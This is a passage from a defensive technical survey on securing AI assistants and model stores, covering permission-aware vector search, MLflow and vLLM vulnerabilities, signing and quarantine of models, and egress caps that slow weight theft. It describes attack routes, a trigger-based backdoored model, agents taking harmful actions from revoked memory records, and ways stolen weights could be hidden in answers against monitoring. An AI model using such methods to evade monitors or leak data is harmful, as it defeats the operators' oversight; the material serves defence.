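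Those figures fit a test in which the user's own tenant kept about 20 passages while other tenants' data grew. At 50,000 passages, the nearest 25 would then include a permitted one in about one search in a hundred. If three departments of equal size shared the store, about eight of the 25 would be permitted on average. Filtering after the search therefore fails mainly for users who are allowed to read only a small part of a large store. They get few results or none, and the assistant may tell them that the archive has no answer.

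Fetching more results helps, but the right number is hard to choose. *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) explains that too few results leave gaps and too many slow the search. It describes a method in the Milvus database that starts with the number of results requested and doubles it until enough pass the filter, running another search after each doubling.

The alternatives depend on how a vector database searches. Most use a graph, usually a type called HNSW, that links each embedding to others near it, which avoids comparing the question with every embedding. A search enters the graph at one point, follows links towards the question's embedding and keeps a list of the best candidates so far. A longer list improves recall but takes more time.

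*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) clarifies terms that different papers use in different ways. A database can mark the permitted passages before a search and check the marks as it moves through the graph. It can also check a passage's tags only when it reaches that passage, which saves work if the rule is complicated. In both cases the search usually still has to pass through forbidden passages, because the links to permitted ones may run through them. A third option is to list the permitted passages first and compare the question with every one, without using the graph. This finds the exact answer but takes too long if the list is very large.

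Databases that apply the filter themselves can still lose recall, although Arceo and Narsing write that they remove the loss entirely and recommend pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. In *RACORN* (2026), two methods that filter during the search never reached 90 percent recall when the filter admitted 1 percent of the vectors or fewer. At 0.1 percent, they found less than 3 percent of the right results. The paper's own method kept recall above 95 percent throughout, but at 0.1 percent a plain scan of the permitted vectors was 6 to 238 times faster, provided the database already had a list of them.

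The recommended products also differ in how they filter. Amanbayev and colleagues found that Milvus kept its recall steady by switching to an exact scan when few vectors passed the filter. With pgvector, PostgreSQL's query planner often chose the approximate index even when an exact scan would have achieved full recall in about the same time. Operators using pgvector should therefore check which plan PostgreSQL picks for the users with the narrowest permissions.

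Security is another reason to filter early. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a document's embedding have no influence on the results of a user who can't read the document. If the system filters after the search, an engineer who gets two passages instead of the usual five could infer that the archive holds something relevant and secret.

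### The inflation factor

*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) measures how much work a shared index wastes with an inflation factor, which is the number of vectors in the index divided by the number a role may read, rounded up. If a role may read 500 of 10,000 vectors, the factor is 20. A search that would normally hold 100 candidates must then hold 2,000 to include about 100 that the role may read.

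Han and colleagues also fitted a formula for search time on their own machine:

```
time = 0.0821 × log2(vectors in index) + 0.1159 × candidates + 2.3110

  100 candidates:     1.1 +  11.6 + 2.3  =   15.0
2,000 candidates:     1.1 + 231.8 + 2.3  =  235.2
```

The shared index makes this role's searches nearly 16 times slower. Almost all the time comes from the length of the candidate list, and the size of the index hardly matters. In this example, the database could instead scan the 500 permitted vectors. Han and colleagues found that scanning is faster than searching the graph for groups of fewer than about 3,000 vectors.

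The factor is based on the assumption that permitted passages are spread evenly through the store. Amanbayev and colleagues compare a filter's share of the whole store with its share of the passages nearest the question, and the two can differ widely. A buyer might have access to 5 percent of the archive but half of the passages closest to a question about suppliers, so a short list would be enough. An engineer who asked the same question might need a much longer list than one sized using the factor.

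### Copying and merging

With one index per role, searches never touch a forbidden vector, but documents shared by several roles are stored several times. In Han and colleagues' three test sets, this would have multiplied storage by 5.3 to 15.1. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) measured a factor of 27 on their data in *HoneyBee*. Giving each user an index raised storage more than 50-fold and sped up searches by less than a factor of two.

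Han and colleagues look for a compromise. They first group documents that are open to exactly the same roles into blocks, then combine the blocks in two ways. Copying a block into another index takes extra storage but adds no vectors that the roles using that index can't read. Merging two blocks avoids the extra storage, but some roles then have to search past vectors they can't read.

Suppose that 4,000 passages are open only to purchasing, 4,000 only to legal, and 2,000 to both.

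| Layout | Vectors stored | Purchasing searches | Legal searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index | 10,000 | 10,000, factor 2 | 10,000, factor 2 |
| Common block merged into purchasing's | 10,000 | 6,000, factor 1 | 4,000, factor 1, and 6,000, factor 3 |
| Common block copied into both | 12,000 | 6,000, factor 1 | 6,000, factor 1 |

The operator sets a storage limit. The main algorithm, Veda, makes copies until it reaches the limit, choosing those that save the most search time per vector added. It then merges blocks wherever that reduces the average search time. A faster version, EffVeda, checks fewer combinations and took 2 to 4 seconds to arrange a million vectors, while Veda took 77 to 1,339 seconds.

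A search then starts with the indexes that contain only permitted vectors. If these supply close enough matches, the search can stop early in the mixed indexes. In the tests, this avoided the longer candidate list in at least 68 percent of visits to a mixed index.

The comparison used two earlier systems. *SIEVE* (2025) builds extra indexes for the filters that were most useful in past queries, and keeps a full index as a fallback. HoneyBee divides the data by role and allows some duplication. The results below are for a million image vectors and 82 roles, with a candidate list of 100 before any inflation.

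| Method | Storage | Queries per second | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index | 1× | 24 | 0.90 to 0.93 at worst |
| HoneyBee | About 1.1× | 163 | 0.90 to 0.93 at worst |
| SIEVE | About 1.1× | 865 | At least 0.99 |
| EffVeda | About 1.1× | 1,913 | At least 0.99 |
| Veda | About 1.1× | 2,024 | At least 0.99 |
| One index per role | 11.4× | 5,766 | At least 0.99 |

Across all three datasets, Veda was on average 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee. Veda's lead was largest at the low storage limit. Zhong and colleagues reported that HoneyBee, at its best, was six times as fast as PostgreSQL's own row-by-row permission checks while using 1.4 times the storage.

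Veda's lead over SIEVE also shrank when users held several roles. In a test that drew combinations of roles evenly, with a candidate list of 100, Veda handled 2,065 queries a second and SIEVE 1,984. That test is closer to a real company, where a buyer may belong to purchasing, a project team and a group for all staff. For users who could read more than 80 percent of the data, Han and colleagues searched one full index and filtered the results.

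They generated the permissions from a benchmark instead of taking them from a company, so savings at a real company may differ. With 82 roles, the documents fell under 757 combinations. That many would also be awkward for the anchors Nouyep and colleagues tested, which build permissions into the embeddings. An anchor needs at least one extra number per policy, so 757 policies would roughly double the length of a 768-number embedding.

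For a manufacturer with tens of thousands of passages, a filter and an exact scan would usually be enough. Access-aware indexes make more sense for stores with millions of passages and many narrow roles.

### When permissions change

A permission changes when a user joins or leaves a group, or when someone restricts a document. Zhong and colleagues note that a company's roles tend to stay the same while the people in them change often. Tags should therefore name roles rather than people. If a buyer moves to another department, the company then only has to update one directory entry, not the vector store.

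OGX can read a user's groups from a signed login token. The token lists the groups the user had when it was issued, so later changes don't take effect until the token is replaced. Short-lived tokens reduce this delay, as does looking up the groups at each query, which adds a few milliseconds.

Changes to document permissions are harder to handle. The purchasing assistant's ingestion job runs at night, so if the legal department restricts a contract at nine in the morning, its passages keep their old tags all day. OGX's design relies on tags never changing and doesn't allow for this. The company could update the tags as soon as the archive's permissions change. It could also check the few passages the search selects against the archive's current permissions, just before building the prompt. This check catches stale tags that allow too much access, but not those that wrongly hide a document.

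Every copy of a passage needs the new tag. In Han and colleagues' design, a map records which indexes hold each block, so withdrawing a role's access to a document changes only the affected indexes. Searches stay correct but gradually become less efficient until the operator rearranges the blocks.

Marking a record as revoked doesn't keep it out of search results if the search ignores the mark. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this in five systems that give agents long-term memory. They stored an old company policy that allowed a harmful action, such as deleting backups, along with the newer policy that forbade it. Two systems, one by default and the other under a non-default setting, returned both policies. These systems ranked the old policy first in every scenario, and agents took the harmful action in more than 40% of trials. A third system marked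 old records internally but didn't pass the mark on to applications, so they couldn't filter by it.

These were outdated facts, not withdrawn access rights, but a stale permission tag can fail in the same way. To address this, Shen and colleagues propose a guard that checks each record when the agent reads it. The guard works only if it receives the mark or if the returned records contradict each other. A contract that has become confidential doesn't contradict other records, so the guard must receive its permission tag.

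*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) proposes a stricter check for agents that act on what they have read. Each grant records the version of the user's permission and the version of the resource, and the system compares both with the current versions at the moment of use. Either comparison can fail on its own. For example, a buyer may lose access to an unchanged contract, or keep access to one that someone has just amended. If the action changes data, the system must do the comparison and the change in one step so that no other update can happen between them.

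Cached answers can bypass all of these checks. To save model time, a gateway may store the answer to a common question and return it to the next person who asks. If a buyer asks first and an engineer asks next, the engineer gets contract terms without any search. The cache should therefore return an answer only to users with the same permissions as the original asker, and discard it when those permissions or the underlying documents change.

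Conversation history needs similar care. OGX keeps it separate for each tenant and checks authorisation at every turn, but it can also have a model summarise long conversations. A summary may still contain the substance of a contract after the buyer loses access to the original, and it carries no tag from the contract unless the application adds one.

Even deleting text from a conversation may not remove its influence, because inference servers keep intermediate results from earlier text to avoid processing it again. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) examines sessions in which an application withdrew some text but the server kept the results computed from it. The model could then still act on the withdrawn text. After a revocation, the safest course is to start a new session and recompute everything.

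### Separate stores or a shared one

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways products keep tenants apart inside one database. Some give each tenant its own namespace or tenant object, while others divide the data by a key. With pgvector, an operator can use PostgreSQL's ordinary permissions, including row-level rules on what each user may read. All of these rely on one database program to enforce the boundary. Running a separate server for each tenant avoids that reliance, but gives the operator more servers to update, monitor and back up.

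The choice between separate stores and a shared one should depend on how much the tenants' documents overlap. Two customers of a software company normally share no documents, so separate stores duplicate nothing, and each search covers only permitted passages. Departments of one company share many documents, so separate stores lead to the 5- to 27-fold growth in storage. Departments' permissions also change more often, and showing a document to the wrong colleague usually does less damage than showing it to another customer.

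Separate servers still need network rules to keep other users out. NVD's *CVE-2025-12805* (2026) describes a flaw in the tool that installed Llama Stack on Red Hat's AI platform. Users had their own instances in separate sections of the cluster, but no network policy restricted access to them, so a user in one section could connect to another user's instance and perhaps read or change its data.

A single flaw in a shared gate, by contrast, exposes every tenant. A provider that serves competing companies should therefore give each its own store and credential, and can still save money by sharing the model servers. The manufacturer can keep one store for its departments and filter by role. A few collections, such as personnel files or acquisition plans, may justify a separate store because so few people need them.

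## Access to model stores: MLflow and public model repositories

The purchasing assistant's model store needs to be accessible only to the two services that read it at start-up and the staff who release models. Buyers and engineers don't need access. A model store can be a plain storage bucket, a public repository such as Hugging Face, or a registry, which catalogues each model's versions and usually points to files in a bucket.

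Anyone with read access to the model store can copy its models, which matters most if the company trained them itself. Write access lets someone change what every server runs the next time it starts. This is dangerous even with a free model, because a tampered file can cause false answers or run an attacker's commands.

Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, shows how little access an attacker needs to copy a model or take over a server that runs it. Hawkins works for an IBM team that attacks clients' systems at their request. On SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building and running models, credentials that could only read the platform and its storage were enough to copy a model. Taking over a server that ran the model required only one more permission, to write to the storage. Hawkins replaced a model file with one that contained a command, which the server would run once someone deployed the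 model. This didn't require permission to change the model registry, because the registry only points to the files. A company therefore has to restrict access to the storage as strictly as access to the registry.

### How MLflow's registry gave away credentials

MLflow is a popular open-source program for managing models that includes a registry. When the registry changes, MLflow can notify another program through a webhook, which sends a message to a web address. It also has a test function that sends a trial message and shows the reply.

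CVE-2026-64849 let outsiders use that test function for server-side request forgery. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record, gives it a score of 9.3 and identifies two gaps in MLflow's address checks. MLflow checked the address the caller supplied but followed redirects without checking where they led. It also looked up the hostname again before sending the request, by which time the name could resolve to a different machine. Either gap could let the request reach the metadata service, and the test function would return the reply to the caller.

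GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes a flaw in MLflow versions before 3.9.0, which didn't check webhook addresses at all. Version 3.10.0 introduced the check that attackers bypassed in August, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. Version 3.15.0 fixed the bypass.

The flaw became public on 2 August and received its CVE number on 17 August, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026). The security company watchTowr saw attacks within hours of the CVE assignment, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August. A company that watches only for new CVE numbers would have had almost no time to react. The evidence watchTowr described to Cyber Daily came from decoys, so the number of real victims is unknown.

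The official record describes the test function as unauthenticated. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) describes the flaw more narrowly, as one that begins with version 3.3.0 and requires valid credentials when MLflow's built-in login is on. That login is off by default. Turning it on blocks people without accounts, but any user with an account can still attempt the attack on an unfixed version.

### The registry's rights and the size of the loss

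Robbie Mueller, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode, told Cyber Daily that the damage depends on the stolen identity's permissions. For a registry that keeps its files in a bucket, the damage varies widely with those permissions.

| What the registry's cloud role allows | What a thief can do with its credentials |
|---|---|
| Reading the model bucket | Copy every model in it |
| Reading and writing the model bucket | Also replace the files that inference servers load |
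| Broad access to the cloud account | Also read other data and secrets, and perhaps take over other machines |

A registry may not need any of these rights. If a release program writes the files and the inference servers read them directly from the bucket, the registry only has to store each model's name, version and location. Some registries transfer the files themselves, so they need access to the bucket, but not to anything else in the account.

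The newer metadata service would probably have refused the forged requests, because the webhook test can't first obtain a session token. Hawkins also recommends restricting which network addresses can connect to the storage, so that someone who stole the registry's credentials could not use them to fetch models from any other address.

Blocking the metadata service doesn't protect credentials kept elsewhere. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4035* describes another MLflow flaw, fixed in version 3.11.0, that let a caller make the server send secrets from its environment variables, including Amazon keys. OffSeq warns that an attacker could use those keys to tamper with model files. An outbound allowlist would help because MLflow had to send the secrets to an address the attacker controlled.

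### The trust_remote_code setting

If a company's servers load models directly from a public repository, an attacker doesn't have to break into the company's own store. A model in a public repository is a folder containing the weights, a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and other small files such as the template for formatting a conversation. If the standard software doesn't yet support the structure, the folder may also contain Python code for building the model.

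The trust_remote_code setting controls whether the software may run that code. It is off by default in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that vLLM and many other programs use to load models. Turning it on lets whoever controls the repository run any code on the machine, as *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) points out. Hugging Face hosts more than 2.1 million models, too many to review by hand.

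Many companies leave the setting off and assume that loading a model is then safe. Between December 2025 and June 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed several flaws that undermined this assumption. These flaws can be triggered only if the operator loads a hostile model, whereas users could trigger the video flaw with a request.

| Flaw in vLLM | What went wrong | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | The configuration code for one model family ignored the setting | 0.11.1 |
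| CVE-2026-22807 | The start-up code ignored the setting for any model | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-4944 | The code for two models always turned the setting on | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-41523 | A separate safety check disappeared in one of Python's running modes | 0.22.0 |

NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail* explains that the configuration file could point to code in a second repository, so someone inspecting the model's own folder would have found no code. The broader start-up flaw ran a model's code before the server accepted any requests and affected models in local folders as well as those on Hugging Face, according to OSV's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026).

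After those two fixes, the code for the NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5 models still hardcoded the value "True" instead of using the operator's choice. Rapid7 calls this an incomplete fix of the earlier flaws. OSV's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files* (2026) describes the same mistake in both files under another number, CVE-2026-27893. Operators who installed version 0.14.1 to fix the video flaw still had this flaw.

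CVE-2026-41523 arose from how vLLM checked a model's configuration file, and didn't involve trust_remote_code. The file can name a mathematical function for vLLM to load, and vLLM used an "assert", a statement programmers normally use to catch their own mistakes, to check that the name belonged to an approved group. Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of the project's advisory, explains that Python removes these statements in its optimised mode, so the attack worked only in that mode. It also required a type of model often used for ranking search results.

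The fixes kept missing cases because vLLM has many separate routines for loading parts of a model, and each has to apply the operator's choice. Developers repaired the reported routine, but others had the same fault or acquired it when someone added a new model. The function behind CVE-2026-41523 does no checking of its own, and Corgea lists about 20 places that call it. Putting the check inside that function would protect all of them and any added later.

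Transformers had similar problems. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, in which a model's configuration file could make the library download and run code even with the setting off. The developers had protected the public version of one configuration field but not the internal version that controlled the download. OSV's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) reports another flaw, in which the model's configuration file overrode the operator's setting.

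SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that Hugging Face released the fix for CVE-2026-4372 on 4 March 2026, but Pluto Security disclosed the flaw only on 4 June. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23 percent of weekly downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Pluto Security counts 232 million downloads of those versions before the fix, but the attack also needed an optional package with only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, so the danger was much smaller than the first figure suggests.

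### Loading only from an internal mirror

In *CVE-2026-4944*, Red Hat recommends loading only trusted models and restricting access to outside repositories. A company can do both if its servers load every model from an internal mirror of approved copies, like those used for software packages. The servers then need no route to Hugging Face.

A mirror would have stopped attacks that fetched code from a second repository, unless someone had copied that repository to the mirror too. It also keeps an approved model from changing if the owner edits the public version or an attacker takes over the owner's account. Like a package mirror, it removes a route for sending stolen data out of the network.

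The company chooses who can write to its mirror, whereas anyone can publish on Hugging Face. If staff copy a hostile model into the mirror, though, a vLLM version with the start-up flaw will run the model's code just as it would from the public site. Developers also have to wait for approval before using a new model, and some will look for a way around the mirror if approval takes weeks.

Popularity is a poor reason to approve a model repository. In spring 2026, HiddenLayer reported a Hugging Face repository that contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to Pluto Security, the repository reached first place on the site's trending list and about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Victims had to run a script themselves, so the number of infected machines was probably much lower than the number of downloads.

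### From quarantine to the inference server

The purchasing assistant's company could bring outside models in through a quarantine and give each later step its own identity:

```
import job          fetch one chosen version from the public repository
                    write to quarantine

test machine        read from quarantine
                    no other connections

build identity      read from quarantine
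                    add new versions to the model store
                    never change or delete existing versions

inference server    read answer-model, version 7

embedding model     read embedding-model, version 3
```

The import job can reach the internet but nothing inside the company except the quarantine. It copies files without loading any model. The test machine loads the model and holds no credentials worth stealing. If hidden code tries to open a connection, the attempt fails and staff have good reason to reject the model. Code that waits for a certain date, or for signs of a real production server, could still pass the test.

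The build identity belongs to the program that releases models, not to a person. A release is also the natural point for the two-person approval that the 2024 government guidance recommends. The storage should block changes to existing versions, so that someone who steals the build identity can add a bad model but can't replace one already in use.

Each inference identity can read only the version it runs. An intruder in the inference server then can't copy the company's other models or alter any of them. The intruder could still try to send out the server's own model through normal traffic. Because permission is tied to a version, every release needs a permissions change, which the company should automate.

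### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone changes the file. The company can record the approved hashes in the inference server's start-up settings and have the server refuse any file that doesn't match. The hashes must not be kept in the model bucket, because someone able to replace a file there could replace its hash too. Hashing a very large model may add a minute or more to each start.

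A signature also shows who approved the file. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a common signing framework, computes a hash of the content and signs the hash. The server can accept any new version with a valid signature from the build identity, so staff don't have to distribute every hash by hand. But checking only the signature would let an attacker bring back an old version with a known fault, which pinning the hash prevents.

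Both checks should cover the whole folder. Operators often sign only the weights, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) shows that an attacker can then change a model's behaviour through its templates and other supporting files. Signing every file and checking it when the model runs would prevent that attack, but the paper reports that people rarely do this on open model sites. The vLLM flaws are another reason to include the configuration file, since several of the attacks started with it.

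There is little evidence on how many publishers sign their models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a July 2025 announcement from NVIDIA that it signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue, but NVIDIA is only one large publisher, and its signatures protect only customers who check them.

Companies often alter a model after downloading it, for example by quantising it (storing its numbers less precisely to save memory). The publisher's signature doesn't match the altered files, so the import job should check any publisher's signature before the files are changed, and the build identity should sign the final files with the company's own key.

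### File formats that hold no code

Many older models use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain code that runs when a program opens it, and Hawkins used this in the SageMaker attack. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes safetensors as a format designed to avoid this risk. A safetensors file stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. The other files in the model's folder can still be used in an attack, so an attacker could still have exploited the vLLM flaws with a model whose weights were in safetensors.

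*PickleBall* (2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads at ten points over about two years. Pickle models were still common, and their monthly downloads were rising. The number of repositories above that threshold also rose, from 2,296 to 16,661, so pickle's share may have fallen.

Hugging Face has a tool that converts models to safetensors and asks their owners to accept the new files. Owners had not accepted 83.5 percent of these requests, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), though some may have converted their models themselves. Both studies are more than a year old, and the situation may have improved. Without waiting for the owners, a company can convert a pickle model on the test machine, where hidden code can do little harm, and then allow only safetensors files in its own store.

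### Logging reads

Hawkins suggests alerting staff when the same identity lists the available models, looks up the details of one and downloads it, all within 24 hours. If the identity then uploads a file, it may be replacing a model. Data scientists routinely do all of this, so their activity will often trigger false alerts. The alert works much better for an inference server, which reads one known version at start-up and has no reason to list models. Hawkins notes that operators have to turn on suitable access logs in MLflow and send them to a central system.

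A log shows which models a thief took and which servers loaded a tampered one, but it doesn't prevent the theft. The thief may finish copying a large model before anyone reads the alert.

### What each step stops

| Step | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Hidden code that runs when staff first load a model | Code that waits until the model is in production |
| Separate build identity | An intruder in an inference server changing models | A thief who steals the build identity |
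| Reading one version only | Copying the company's other models | Copying the model the server already runs |
| Pinned hashes | Changes after approval | Faults already there at approval |
| Signatures | Files from anyone without the signing key | Misuse of the signing system, as in LiteLLM's October release |
| Safetensors only | Code hidden in the weights file | Code in other files |
| Read logs | Nothing directly, but they reveal unusual access | Copying that looks like a normal start-up |

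None of these steps detects a model that someone has trained to misbehave. For example, a model might answer questions about contracts correctly unless a certain supplier's name appears, in which case it reports that the supplier owes nothing. Its weights would be ordinary numbers in a safe format, with a matching hash and a valid signature, and staff could test it with thousands of questions without ever using that name.

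Network rules keep such a model from sending data out by itself, but they can't correct its answers. The company can reduce the risk by taking models only from publishers it has reason to trust. The application can also show the original contract clause beside each answer, so the buyer can see what the supplier owes without relying on the model.

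## Slowing the theft of model weights by limiting outbound traffic

A thief who can read a model's weights still has to get them out of the network. The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte (TB), or a trillion bytes, so limiting the volume of outbound traffic could delay their theft by months without users ever noticing the limit. No practical limit on volume would stop the theft of a clause of the supplier's contract, which takes up only a few hundred bytes.

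### Estimating how long a theft would take

```
                        size of the weights after compression
days to steal them  =  ---------------------------------------
                        bytes per day that can leave unnoticed
```

A cap on outbound traffic makes stealing model weights much slower. Without one, only the speed of the connection limits the transfer, so 1 TB can leave in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or in a little over two hours at 1 gigabit a second.

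| Volume that can leave unnoticed each day | Time to steal 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 day |
| 100 GB | 10 days |
| 10 GB | 100 days |
| 1 GB | 2.7 years |

The volume in the left column can be lower than the cap. A thief who sends extra traffic can use only the gap between normal traffic and the cap, while one who disguises the data as ordinary answers can also use part of the normal traffic.

The lowest workable cap depends on how much data users receive. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, about 30 kilobytes. A thousand employees using the purchasing assistant would then receive 30 MB a day, and under a cap of 100 MB a day, sending out 1 TB would take 27 years. A public service with 100 million such users sends 3 TB a day. It can't set its total cap below that, so its safety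 depends mostly on how much of the legitimate traffic a thief could misuse.

The cap also has to apply to the combined outbound traffic of all the servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of a thief who takes a small piece of the weights from each of 10,000 servers. If each server could send 1 GB a day, they could leak 1 TB in under two and a half hours. The cap is best placed at the outer edge of the zone that holds both the servers and the model store, because a server legitimately loads the whole model file from the store every time it starts. Copying a new model to another data centre needs a separate route with its own approval.

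If a theft takes days or weeks, staff have time to notice it and cut the connection. If it takes years, the thief may end up with an outdated model. An outdated model could still be dangerous, because whoever has the weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

### Anthropic's limits and RAND's security levels

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its model weights. Its security systems can block traffic when an unusual volume suggests a theft. The company expects the limits to become low enough that even a thief who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before being detected. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot put its cap into the formula.

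In the full report on its new protections, Anthropic described the limit on outbound traffic as experimental and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. That would make it hard to sell access to the model. The work had already been useful because Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems before it could limit the flow.

The bandwidth limits were still in place in summer 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's report, lists them among ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so readers can't tell whether the limits have known gaps. Anthropic also said that, in its view, no developer of frontier models, itself included, could currently stop a state attacker using previously unknown flaws.

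RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale for such defences in 2024. Rinberg and colleagues summarise its five security levels.

| Level | Attackers the defence can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations |
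| SL5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

Anthropic's 2025 security target was close to SL3. It covered criminal groups and corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Rinberg and colleagues want to help developers move from SL3 to SL4 by making a hidden theft take months or years instead of hours.

### How far compression shrinks the weights

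Compression reduces the numerator in the formula. Companies often compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed versions have to work well and quickly without more training. A thief can compress the weights further, because a damaged copy is enough if more training can repair it.

Brown and colleagues tested how small such a copy could be. They replaced groups of weights with approximate values from a shared table, then restored the model and trained it a little more. They measured the resulting loss of accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

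| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, but it is closer to 14-fold. The larger model lost much more accuracy, perhaps because it got only a twentieth as much repair training. At 3.01 bits, an existing method for running models efficiently did just as well as theirs.

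They also suggest that thieves could compress the weights 100-fold or more. That claim rests mainly on Llama-3-70B, whose weights stayed close to the originals when compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits each. But they never ran the compressed model to check whether it still worked. The best-supported figure is therefore 14-fold, which comes from a very small model.

Even that weakens a cap considerably. A 1 TB file would shrink to about 71 GB, so a cap of 10 GB a day would delay the thief by a week instead of 100 days. To restore the 100-day delay, the operator would have to lower the cap to about 0.7 GB a day.

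Many companies already run their models at a half or a quarter of the original size. A thief who steals a file with 4 bits per weight can shrink it only by another factor of 3.5 by compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight. Operators can avoid confusion about the starting size by estimating the compressed size from the number of weights instead of the size of the file on the server. At 1.15 bits each, a trillion weights take up 144 GB.

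Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to compress. Extra training that made the weights less regular raised the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the copy was in use. It survived further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark could help the owner recognise a stolen model and find the leak, but it doesn't slow the theft.

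### The objection from image and video services

A service that sends pictures and video needs a cap so loose that it may not protect the weights at all. Brown and colleagues assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 TB) and a thief who controls up to 200,000 user accounts and can use up to a tenth of the data those accounts receive. The table gives the time needed to steal the weights at those upper limits, with and without the 32-fold compression they assume.

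| What an average user receives each day | Volume the thief can use each day | Full file | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of voice | 607 GB | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The last column is pessimistic, since even 28-fold compression clearly damaged the small model. But without any compression, adding video still cuts the time needed to steal the full file from 16 years to an afternoon.

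Brown and colleagues respond that the language model can run on separate servers that send only text, including instructions to an image or video generator on other machines. The tight cap then applies to the language model's servers, and the loose one only to the machines that generate images or video. This works if the link between the two groups is also capped. However, only the loose cap protects the image model's weights, and the approach doesn't suit a single model that produces speech or pictures itself.

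Another proposal, credited to Greenblatt, is to compress answers before they leave, so that the cap can be lower. Plain text compresses well, but images and video are normally compressed already, so this would help image and video services least, even though they have the biggest problem.

Slowing a theft also achieves little unless someone is likely to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. At that rate, a thief who needs 188 days succeeds 83 percent of the time. If better monitoring raised the daily chance to 1 percent, the same thief would succeed 15 percent of the time.

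### Re-checking answers on separate machines

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to slow theft without tightening the cap on outbound traffic, by limiting how much of the legitimate traffic a thief could misuse. The method relies on a language model's answers being almost repeatable. The model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers are all generated from a starting value called the seed. Another machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose almost all the same tokens. Tiny rounding differences in the calculations cause the exceptions.

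The check has three steps:

1. A server between the model and the users logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated machine with a trusted copy of the model re-checks a random sample of the answers.
3. Security staff investigate if the answers differ from the expected ones by more than rounding can explain.

Re-checking an answer takes less compute than generating it because the model can process a finished answer all at once instead of one token at a time. A small sample of answers can also be enough. If a thief has altered 1 percent of the answers, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one altered answer.

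The method gives an upper limit on how much data a thief could send, however the thief encodes it. If the checker would accept only one token at a given position in the answer, that token can't carry any stolen data. If it would accept two, the token can carry at most one bit, and with eight the limit is three bits. Without a check, any token in the vocabulary could appear, which allows about 16 bits per token.

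Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity, so stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long.

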